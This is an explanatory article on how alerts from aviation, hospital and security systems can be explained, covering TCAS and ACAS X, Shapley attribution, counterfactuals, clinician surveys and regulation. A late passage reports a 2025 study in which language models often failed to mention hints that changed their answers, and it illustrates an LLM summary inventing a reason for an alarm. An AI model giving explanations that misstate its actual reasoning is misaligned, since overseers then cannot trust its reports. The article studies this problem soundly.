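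| Expects the problem | log 0.85 − 0.8 = −0.96 | log 1 − 1.2 = −1.2 | Short alert |
| Does not expect it | log 0.25 − 0.8 = −2.19 | log 1 − 1.2 = −1.2 | Full alert |

The real planner chooses a whole sequence of alerts at once, because the main drawback of a long alert is that it delays the next one. It tries to make the listener's beliefs about the current problems as accurate as possible over the scene. Das and colleagues divided each scene into seven slots of 2.25 seconds. A full alert took three slots, a shortened alert took two, and a beep took one.

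In one scene, the briefing covered drone 1's battery, drone 3's wind speed and drone 4's altitude, but not drone 3's distance. The two assistants used the seven slots as follows.

| | Standard assistant | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | Drone 1, battery (slots 1–3) | Battery (slots 1–2) |
| Second alert | Drone 3, wind speed (slots 4–6) | Drone 3, distance (slots 3–5) |
| Third alert | Beep (slot 7) | Altitude (slots 6–7) |

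The standard assistant spent six slots on two problems that the listener already expected and never mentioned the unexpected one.

Participants who had the planner caught more of the problems, and most of the gain came in scenes where the briefing had covered only a few of them.

| Briefing covered | Planner | Standard assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Most problems | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Few problems | 86.0% | 74.5% |
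| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |

The overall difference was significant (p = 0.003), but the difference in the well-briefed scenes was not. Participants with the planner were also better at telling critical values from harmless ones, and were not significantly more inclined to click. In the poorly briefed scenes, they found problems about half a second sooner. They rated the planner helpful in 93% of scenes, compared with 84% for the standard assistant, and did not report significantly more mental effort.

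People understood the shortened alerts well. Their first click afterwards was correct 93% of the time, compared with an expected 29% for someone going by the words alone. They could also read the numbers on the screen, but their expectations before the scene influenced their choice even after Das and colleagues allowed for those numbers. Participants took 0.62 seconds longer to find the problem after the end of a shortened alert than after the end of a full one, because they had to work out the missing part. But the shortened alert was 1.15 seconds shorter, so they still found the problem about half a second sooner, counting from its start.

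The less-briefed people gained most, although Das and colleagues had predicted that the well-briefed would, since they could fill in more for themselves. This happened because of the problems the planner's alerts covered. It gave alerts for 94% of the problems missing from the briefings, compared with 38% for the standard assistant. It also left time for problems that arose late in a scene, which the standard assistant never reached.

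The shortened wording may have mattered less than the choice of which problems to mention. In seven of the ten poorly briefed scenes, the planner's schedule contained no shortened alerts. Fifteen of its 21 shortened alerts came in the well-briefed scenes, where the gain was not significant. A simpler assistant that skipped the problems the listener already knew about and named the rest in full might therefore do nearly as well. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of problems, the timing and the wording varied together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects.

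The shortage of time was also partly artificial, because a full alert lasted only 2.8 seconds but blocked the channel for three slots, or 6.75 seconds. Four full alerts spoken back to back would have taken about 11 seconds, although a listener might have struggled to act on them at that rate.

The larger limitation for explanation is that the alerts identified a problem but not the assistant's basis for reporting it. "Battery low" gives no threshold, margin or reason. An alert could also omit reasons the operator already knows. For example, a pilot who has learned that TCAS alerts depend on time to the closest approach does not need to hear that again during a climb. But Das and colleagues wrote the briefings, so they knew what their participants had just read. An alerting system would have to estimate what a pilot remembers from a course taken months ago.

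### Before, at and after the alert

An explanation does not have to compete with the response for time if it comes earlier or later.

| Moment | Time available | What to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hours | The alert criterion, what the system cannot detect, and why many alerts are false |
| Continuous display | The whole period before an alert | Where the threshold is now, and how close the situation is to it |
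| At the alert | Seconds to minutes | What to do, then the facts specific to this case |
| Review afterwards | Hours or days | What the system detected, and what would have happened without a response |

Training is a good time to explain anything that is true of every alert. In the 2001 paper on cockpit alerting systems, Pritchett discusses the benefits and difficulties of teaching pilots more about how these systems work, and what such training implies for the system's role and for pilots' trust. Training can help pilots accept false alarms. If pilots know that the designers deliberately set a low threshold to catch real hazards, they can see an unnecessary alert as an expected result rather than a sign that the system is broken. This takes too long to explain during an alert, when pilots also have the most reason to doubt the explanation.

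Pritchett also discusses the conflicting messages pilots often receive about how to use alerting systems. For example, an instructor might tell pilots to follow every command immediately but also remind them they are responsible for judging whether it is safe. Explaining the alerting logic will not settle which instruction takes priority, so the procedures have to be consistent as well.

The UK CAA guidance includes several explanations of this kind, which together would take far longer than 2.4 seconds to give. Pilots should know that alert thresholds vary with altitude, that TCAS may command a climb or descent through the other aircraft's altitude, and that the bearing on the traffic display is not accurate enough to justify a turn based on the display alone. That last fact might have helped the airline pilots who added turns to TCAS commands in Pritchett and Hansman's first experiment.

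Some evidence suggests that training changes what pilots do. Fleming and Pritchett (2015), in *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, describe a programme that put pilots in a flight simulator linked to simulated air traffic control, where TCAS and the controller sometimes gave conflicting information. Among the study's 34 pilots, those who took the programme complied more than the rest when the information conflicted. Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS*, found that the training also reduced overly sharp manoeuvres, which have injured passengers and crew on real flights.

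Trained pilots began complying sooner than untrained pilots, but the average percentage of compliance across all the encounters did not differ significantly between the two groups. There may have been little room for improvement, since Pritchett and Fleming report that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time a command was active. The evidence is also limited because the researchers compared pilots from two separate experiments. In addition, the programme combined demonstrations with practice in staged events (Fleming and Pritchett, 2013, *Examining an improved pilot training program for TCAS*), so practice alone might have produced some of the benefit.

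A continuous display can show things that change too often to teach in advance, such as how close an aircraft is to triggering an alert. Operators can study the display while nothing is wrong, which can make a later alert less surprising. The evidence that this changes people's reactions comes mainly from the parallel-approach experiments that Pritchett and Hansman began, and it may not apply to pilots who have to follow commands.

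Such a display can also explain why no action is needed. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, remote operators supervised an automated vehicle with a visual alert that told them about the system's state after the vehicle had stopped. Without the alert, operators became more likely to intervene, apparently because they felt pressure to do something. The researchers had expected them to miss more of the occasions when they had to intervene.

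TCAS gives pilots a short time to prepare between the continuous display and the command. A traffic advisory, which draws attention to a nearby aircraft without commanding a manoeuvre, can come up to 48 seconds before the closest approach. Both thresholds are longest at high altitude, where the advisory comes about 13 seconds before a command would. Under UK CAA guidance, one pilot should then get ready to respond while the other looks for the traffic. The advisory is a better time than the command to show pilots which aircraft is the problem and how it is moving, though they must not manoeuvre based on the display alone.

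Once the alert sounds, the explanation should contain only what the operator could not have learned earlier and might use now, such as which aircraft is the threat or that a sensor's signal is poor. The evidence that people can use reasons at this point comes mostly from decision aids. Reasons helped students who had 12 seconds to choose a vehicle, but that is more than twice as long as the pilot in the worked example had for everything before the climb. Professional navigators also took longer to understand an autonomous ship's decisions when the display showed more information.

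Letting operators request details can save time. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an uninhabited-vehicle experiment in which people who could request extra information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. Even this is probably too slow for TCAS commands. Under UK CAA guidance, pilots should respond within five seconds even if they believe there is no threat, so they have to respond before checking the reason.

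A review can show whether the response to an alert was necessary, which the alert itself cannot. An analyst with the recorded flight paths can estimate how close the aircraft would have come if the pilots had not responded. Pilots could then learn how often alerts are false from cases they remember, instead of from a general statistic. The UK CAA guidance already uses real incidents in training to show what happens when pilots respond incorrectly. The FAA's *AC 120 55C CHG 1*, a circular on the use of TCAS, also provides for follow-up after TCAS events.

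The review should start from a recording, not the operator's memory. In Das and colleagues' experiment, participants with the planner caught more problems but were no better at reporting afterwards which values had been critical. One said they forgot each problem as the next came up. The evidence that reviews improve later responses is weaker than the evidence for training. The closest test is in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, where a message about misplaced trust did not improve accuracy, but that message was only a general instruction to be careful.

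## How can an alert from a learned model be explained?

A display can show an alert criterion only if the criterion is simple enough to draw. In 1997, Pritchett and Hansman concluded that designers who want pilots to understand an alerting system must choose an algorithm that can be explained to them, as well as a good way to display it. They expected this to become harder as alerting tasks grew more complex and performance requirements stricter, because the best algorithms might have too many dimensions to display.

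Many hospital alerts now come from learned models rather than from hand-written rules. A learned model is a program whose internal numbers come from fitting it to data, such as the records of thousands of past patients. It may combine dozens of inputs, and the effect of each can depend on all the others.

A learned model with several inputs has no single boundary that a display can draw. A limit of 1,350 feet depends on one number, so a display can show it as a line. A rule with two inputs, such as distance and closing speed, makes a curve on a chart. With seven inputs, a flat chart can show two and must hold the other five fixed. If each of those five can take ten values, showing the whole rule takes 100,000 charts. A display could draw only the chart that currently applies, but its boundary would move whenever any of the other five inputs changed. The MIT alert area in the parallel-approach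 experiments had the same drawback.

### A collision rule stored as a table

ACAS X, the newer alternative to TCAS, is partway between a written rule and a learned model. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies many if-then rules. ACAS X replaces most of those rules with a table that gives a numerical penalty for every available command in each situation, and it chooses the command with the lowest penalty.

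The table for climbs and descents has five variables: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and the previous command. The version for uncrewed aircraft also commands turns. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), its horizontal logic uses seven variables to choose a strong or weak turn in either direction, or no turn.

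Engineers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing a command. They also specify how likely the other aircraft is to speed up, slow down or change course, and how long pilots may take to respond. A computer then works backwards from the moment of collision, calculating the expected penalty for each command at each earlier moment by averaging over the situations that might follow. Each entry in the finished table therefore summarises many possible futures, and no engineer wrote down a reason for it.

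Some of the results would surprise a pilot. Katz and colleagues show a simplified table in which the system gives no command when a collision is moments away, because neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the system also waits until it is clearer whether the other one will pass above or below. Both behaviors make sense once explained, but a pilot watching an aircraft approach at the same altitude might think the system is faulty.

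ACAS X also allows for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is now by averaging the costs over its possible positions. The costs below are invented.

| Command | Cost if the other aircraft is slightly above | Cost if it is slightly below | Average if 70% likely to be above | Average if 50% likely to be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Descend | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
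| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

A collision-avoidance system commands a descent if the other aircraft is 70% likely to be above, but waits if it is equally likely to be above or below. A completely accurate explanation of the descent would be that it had an expected cost of 0.125, compared with 0.150 for waiting. A pilot could do little with those numbers, because the cost combines the risk of a collision with penalties for unnecessary commands and has no natural unit like feet or seconds. "Traffic probably above you" leaves out most of the calculation but gives the pilot something to compare with the view outside.

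*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also describes a proposal by researchers to replace the table with a neural network to save memory. Engineers could then no longer look up an individual entry, but they could still use verification software to check general properties, for example that the network always commands an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is below. Such a check provides evidence that the system is safe, but a pilot can't learn from it why a particular command appeared.

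The designers of ACAS X relied more on making its commands acceptable than on explaining its logic. The version for airliners uses the same set of vertical commands as TCAS. Engineers tuned the system so that it rarely reverses a command or sends an aircraft through the other's altitude, because Katz and colleagues consider this critical for pilots' trust. The designers also used records of real TCAS alerts to find those caused by the structure of the airspace, and greatly reduced these unnecessary alerts, which left fewer to explain.

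### Dividing a risk score among its inputs

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, which estimates the risk that a patient in cardiac intensive care will deteriorate. Every five minutes, it assembles 86 inputs and combines the estimates of three machine-learning models. To explain the risk score, it uses feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs.

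The usual method is based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. For example, a model might estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from two findings. One is the level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the body is under severe stress.

| Findings | Estimated risk |
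|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| High lactate only | 15% |
| Low blood pressure only | 10% |
| Both | 30% |

A patient with both findings has a risk of 30%, which is 25 percentage points above the baseline. The method adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the risk.

| Order | Points from lactate | Points from blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
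| Blood pressure first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 15 | 10 |

The alert can then read "Sepsis risk 30%: baseline 5, high lactate +15, low blood pressure +10".

With n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the model's estimate when it has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The contributions always add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline, and an input that never changes the estimate gets zero. Shapley's is the only division that meets a short list of conditions like these.

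Calculating Shapley values directly is impossible for a model with 86 inputs, because the calculation uses every subset of the inputs and there are about 8 × 10²⁵ of them. SHAP, the most widely used set of methods for calculating Shapley values, has an exact shortcut for models built from decision trees and approximations for others.

### What the points leave out

A model normally needs a value for every input, so "without lactate" means substituting another lactate value, usually one typical of a comparison group. The choice of group changes how many points each input gets. The patient above gets 15 points from lactate and 10 from blood pressure when compared with a healthy patient. Compared with patients who have low blood pressure but normal lactate, the same patient gets 20 extra points, all from lactate. Both answers are correct, but a nurse who sees only the points can't tell which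 comparison the system made.

The points also don't show how the findings work together. In the example, ten of the 25 points appear only when the patient has both findings, and the method splits them equally between the two. Another model might give a risk of 20% for high lactate alone and 15% for low blood pressure alone, with the two effects simply adding together. Its display would be identical, with a baseline of 5, 15 points for lactate and 10 for blood pressure. If the lactate result was a laboratory error, the correct estimate would be 10% from the original model and 15% from the other one. Subtracting lactate's 15 points from the total of 30 gives 15% in both cases, which is right only for the other model.

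Attribution describes what influenced the model, which may not be what is making the patient ill. Boulanger tested this by training a model without any measurements of the body, using only the 29 columns that record how staff documented and managed the patient, such as when they made notes. The test used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that leads to deterioration than to one that does not. This model scored 0.767, compared with 0.816 for the full system and 0.5 for guessing.

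Much of what such a model detects may therefore be the staff's own concern. For example, doctors tend to order extra tests for patients they are worried about, so a model can learn that extra tests predict deterioration. An attribution that lists "blood gas test ordered" as a reason would be faithful to the model, but the doctor who ordered the test would learn nothing from it. Removing the 29 columns lowered the full system's score by only 0.007, so a designer could leave them out and get more useful reasons with almost no loss of accuracy.

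The points also do not show whether the alert is correct or what to do about it. A mislabelled blood sample adds as many points as a genuine one. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026) note in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* that lactate also depends on adrenaline and on how well the liver clears it, so a high reading has several possible causes with different treatments. They recommend that staff respond to an alert by reassessing the patient, not by giving antibiotics automatically.

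Attribution can still help a nurse who knows, for example, that a patient's blood pressure is always low. Without such knowledge, the nurse gets a list of readings that are probably already in the patient's record.

### Counterfactuals and models people can read

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. Suppose the sepsis model raises an alert at a risk of 20% or more. The patient's risk would have been 10% with normal lactate and 15% with normal blood pressure, so the display could show "No alert if lactate were normal" or "No alert if blood pressure were normal".

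A counterfactual is more useful than the points to a nurse who doubts one reading, because it shows whether the alert depends on that reading. Here the alert depends on both readings, so a normal result from repeating either test could be enough to dismiss it. If the risk with normal lactate had still been 25%, repeating the lactate test would not have been enough. A counterfactual also includes the effect of findings in combination, which the points obscure.

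When a model has many inputs, there may be thousands of changes to them that would cancel an alert, so the designer has to choose which to show. The smallest change may be useless, such as "No alert if the patient were 12 years younger", which nobody can check or act on. Designers can show only changes to readings that staff can repeat, or to those that are most often wrong.

Counterfactuals are also easy to mistake for advice. Boulanger cites interviews in which intensive-care doctors wanted to know which factors were driving a prediction and how it would change if they intervened. A counterfactual shows how the prediction would change if the model were given a different input, but doesn't show how a treatment would affect the patient. A drug that raises blood pressure might bring the risk score below 20% while the infection continues to spread. To predict the effect of a treatment, researchers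 need evidence about what happens to similar patients who do and do not receive it.

The other approach is to use a model simple enough for people to read. A hospital could give two points for high lactate, one for low blood pressure and one for a fast heart rate, and raise an alert at three points. Anyone could see why the alert sounded, how close a patient was to the threshold, and which finding would have to return to normal to cancel it. The explanation would be accurate because it would be the rule itself. Early warning scores such as NEWS, which nurses can add up at the bedside, work in much this way.

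The usual objection to simple scores is that they are less accurate. In a general intensive-care population, the previous version of MedROAD had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for NEWS2, the current version of NEWS. But NEWS2 is a general-purpose score that was not fitted to those patients' records. A fairer test would compare the complex model with the best simple model fitted to the same data, and the difference in AUROC might then be much smaller than 0.15.

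Boulanger notes that some researchers think high-stakes decisions call for readable models, and that explanations added afterwards can create unwarranted confidence. MedROAD keeps the complex model and relies mainly on calibration for trust. In a calibrated model, about 30% of patients with a displayed risk of 30% should deteriorate. Staff can use this to judge how seriously to take alerts at a given risk level, but not to tell which of two patients with the same score is the false alarm.

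### How clinicians respond to hospital alerts

Clinicians' opinions of these alerts have been mostly lukewarm. *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System* gives interim results from a frequently cited study of a machine-learning sepsis alert. Five months after a hospital introduced the alert, researchers began asking staff about individual alerts soon after they occurred. Among those who replied about the first 247 alerts, 40% of nurses and 13% of doctors and other prescribers found the alert helpful. Ginestra and colleagues published the full study, which covered 362 alerts, in 2019.

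*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model behind the alert had a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%. It wrongly flagged only 2% of patients without severe sepsis, but it missed about three-quarters of those who had it. An alert therefore multiplied the odds of severe sepsis by 0.26 / 0.02 = 13, which is strong evidence by the standards of medical tests. But if 3% of patients had the condition, an alert would raise the probability to only about 29%, so about seven in ten alerts would be false.

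*Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* describes staff reactions to another warning system. Staff changed the patient's care after about half of the alerts, most often by monitoring more closely, ordering basic tests or starting treatments such as fluids and antibiotics. But fewer than half of the staff found the alert helpful, and fewer than a third thought it improved care. In about 80% of cases, they considered the patient stable before and after the alert. In a third of cases, they thought the readings that triggered it were wrong or unimportant.

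Showing those readings prominently could have saved time in these cases by letting staff dismiss the alert sooner. It might also have lowered their opinion of the system by making obvious how often the system reacted to unimportant readings. A hospital that judged explanations by whether they made staff like the alert more might then reject a useful explanation.

A more recent survey suggests that a lack of reasons is not the main complaint. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 42 of 80 trainee doctors found both their hospital's sepsis alert and the advisor that accompanied it unhelpful. Only 18 found the alert helpful, while 33 found the advisor helpful. The 67 who thought at least one of the tools unhelpful gave these reasons most often:

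| Complaint | Share of the 67 trainees |
|---|---|
| Alerts for patients who clearly did not have sepsis | 74.6% |
| Alerts after staff had already ordered the right care | 68.7% |
| Too many alerts | 67.2% |
| Alerts that interrupted work when the trainee opened a record | 50.7% |

An explanation would solve none of these problems, though it might help a trainee dismiss an obviously wrong alert faster. The hospital could deal with the second complaint by having the system check existing orders before raising an alert, and with the fourth by changing when the alert appears.

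Clinicians also ask for explanations. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek et al., 2025) reviewed 50 studies of healthcare workers' views. Some clinicians distrusted electronic warning systems because the algorithms were opaque, and some suggested explaining what an alert was based on. They also wanted fewer alerts, feedback, and evidence from outside studies that the system worked. Some studies suggested that predictions were more useful to junior staff, who may also have the least knowledge for questioning an explanation.

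Accuracy also varies greatly between products and hospitals. Azamfirei and colleagues cite an evaluation of a widely used commercial sepsis model in 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. They contrast this model with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers studied in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between patients. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, so they may have responded fastest to patients who were easier to diagnose and treat.

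None of these hospital studies compared the same alert with and without an explanation, so they can't show whether explanations improve the response. The closest evidence is Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with written cases, in which heat maps did not protect clinicians from biased advice. A hospital could run a better test by randomly assigning wards to receive the same sepsis alert with or without its reasons, then measuring how quickly staff treated patients who had sepsis and how often they treated patients without it.

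### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of readings into a short, more readable account. This is useful for security alerts, because analysts have far too many to investigate in detail. An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network for signs of an attack, and in practice over 90% of its alarms may be false.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), volunteers at a university did the analyst's task of judging alarms about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in to the same account from two distant cities within a short time. In one example, the logins came from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart. A table gave the number of successful and failed logins in each city, the type of internet provider, and the probability that the user had a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a person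 seem to be in another country. Participants could also consult a guide to typical travel times. They then either passed the alarm to a senior analyst or dismissed it.

For one group, half of the 50 alarms were false. For the other, 86% were.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of alarms passed on that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
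| Average time per alarm | 15.6 s | 21.4 s |

Most of the fall from 80% to 33% can be explained by the larger share of false alarms, without any change in judgement. Going by its medians, the group with fewer false alarms passed on 83% of real attacks and about 21% of false alarms. At the same rates, someone given seven real attacks and 43 false alarms would pass on about six real attacks and nine false alarms, so only about 39% of those alerts would be real. The extra time is a better sign that false alarms made the work harder.

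A language model could summarise the Seattle and Moscow alarm like this: "The account logged in from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, which is too short for any flight between them. There is no sign of a VPN. Three failed logins in Moscow suggest someone was guessing the password." The summary takes about ten seconds to read, but it saves time only if the analyst does not check every statement against the table and the guide.

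The last sentence of the summary is also a problem, because the failed logins it mentions played no part in raising the alarm. The actual rule for impossible travel uses only the distance and time between logins. Three failed logins could just as well come from an employee mistyping a password. An analyst who read the sentence as the system's reason for the alert would think the system had found two independent signs of an attack, when it had found only one.

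An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. A designer can test this by changing the stated reason and running the system again. The alarm would still sound if there had been no failed logins in Moscow, but not if the logins had been 20 hours apart. This shows that the time between the logins triggered the alarm, and that the language model added the claim about password guessing.

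The addition may still be worth reading. The VPN figure did not trigger the alarm either, but a good analyst would check it first. The summary should put what triggered the alarm on one line and other evidence on another.

The hospital system MedROAD limits this risk by restricting its language model to summarising the risk score and the attribution, without making a diagnosis. A filter checks the text against the patient's data, and if the text fails, the system uses a fixed template instead. Boulanger has not yet tested the quality of these summaries with clinicians. The filter can catch an invented lactate reading, but a sentence that suggests a false connection between true facts is harder to catch.

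Faithfulness is harder to check when the language model also makes the decision. Gao and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 50 doctors reviewed standard cases of chest pain and made more accurate decisions after seeing recommendations from GPT-4. A model like this can give a reason for its recommendation, but it writes the reason as it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reason matches the calculation behind the recommendation.

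In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how often a model's explanation matches its actual reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently changed its decision, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both and may do better or worse, but an alerting system could have the same fault. If a model raised an alert because a colleague's note said "looks suspicious", but its explanation cited only the login times, the analyst would count the colleague's opinion twice, once from the note and once from the alert.

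Designers can avoid much of this problem if a fixed rule or a separate model raises the alert and the language model only describes it. They can then check the description against the rule or model, which they can rerun with different inputs.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, software that supports clinicians' decisions may not count as a medical device, depending partly on whether clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets this legal exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29. Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption is still legal but must follow the rules for devices.

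Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a continuous heart trace, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA recommends supporting independent review with a plain-language description of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show the information relevant to the patient, including any missing or corrupted inputs, and put the most important facts first. This is closer to a description of the whole system plus the patient's data than to a list of Shapley values. Most of the recommendations concern what the software provides,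 not whether it helps clinicians catch more errors, although FDA says some developers may need to test usability.

Alerts that need an urgent response do not qualify, however good the explanation. FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that people rely too heavily on automation when they have to act quickly. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar information may be exempt from regulation, but the same software predicting the risk over the next 24 hours is a device. An alert that analyses continuous signals from a bedside monitor is also a device, because it fails the rule about signals. Most deterioration alerts that hospitals would like to explain probably fall into one of these groups.

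The 2026 guidance did not greatly change this policy. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA moved urgency from the criterion about supporting a professional's judgement, where it was in the 2022 version, to the one about independent review. FDA still does not say how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical, so it is unclear whether a sepsis alert that gives staff six hours' warning would qualify.

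The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop the system. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

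The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation, so a developer could try to meet these duties with attribution, a simple model or good training. As passed, the Act applies the duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028, at the latest.
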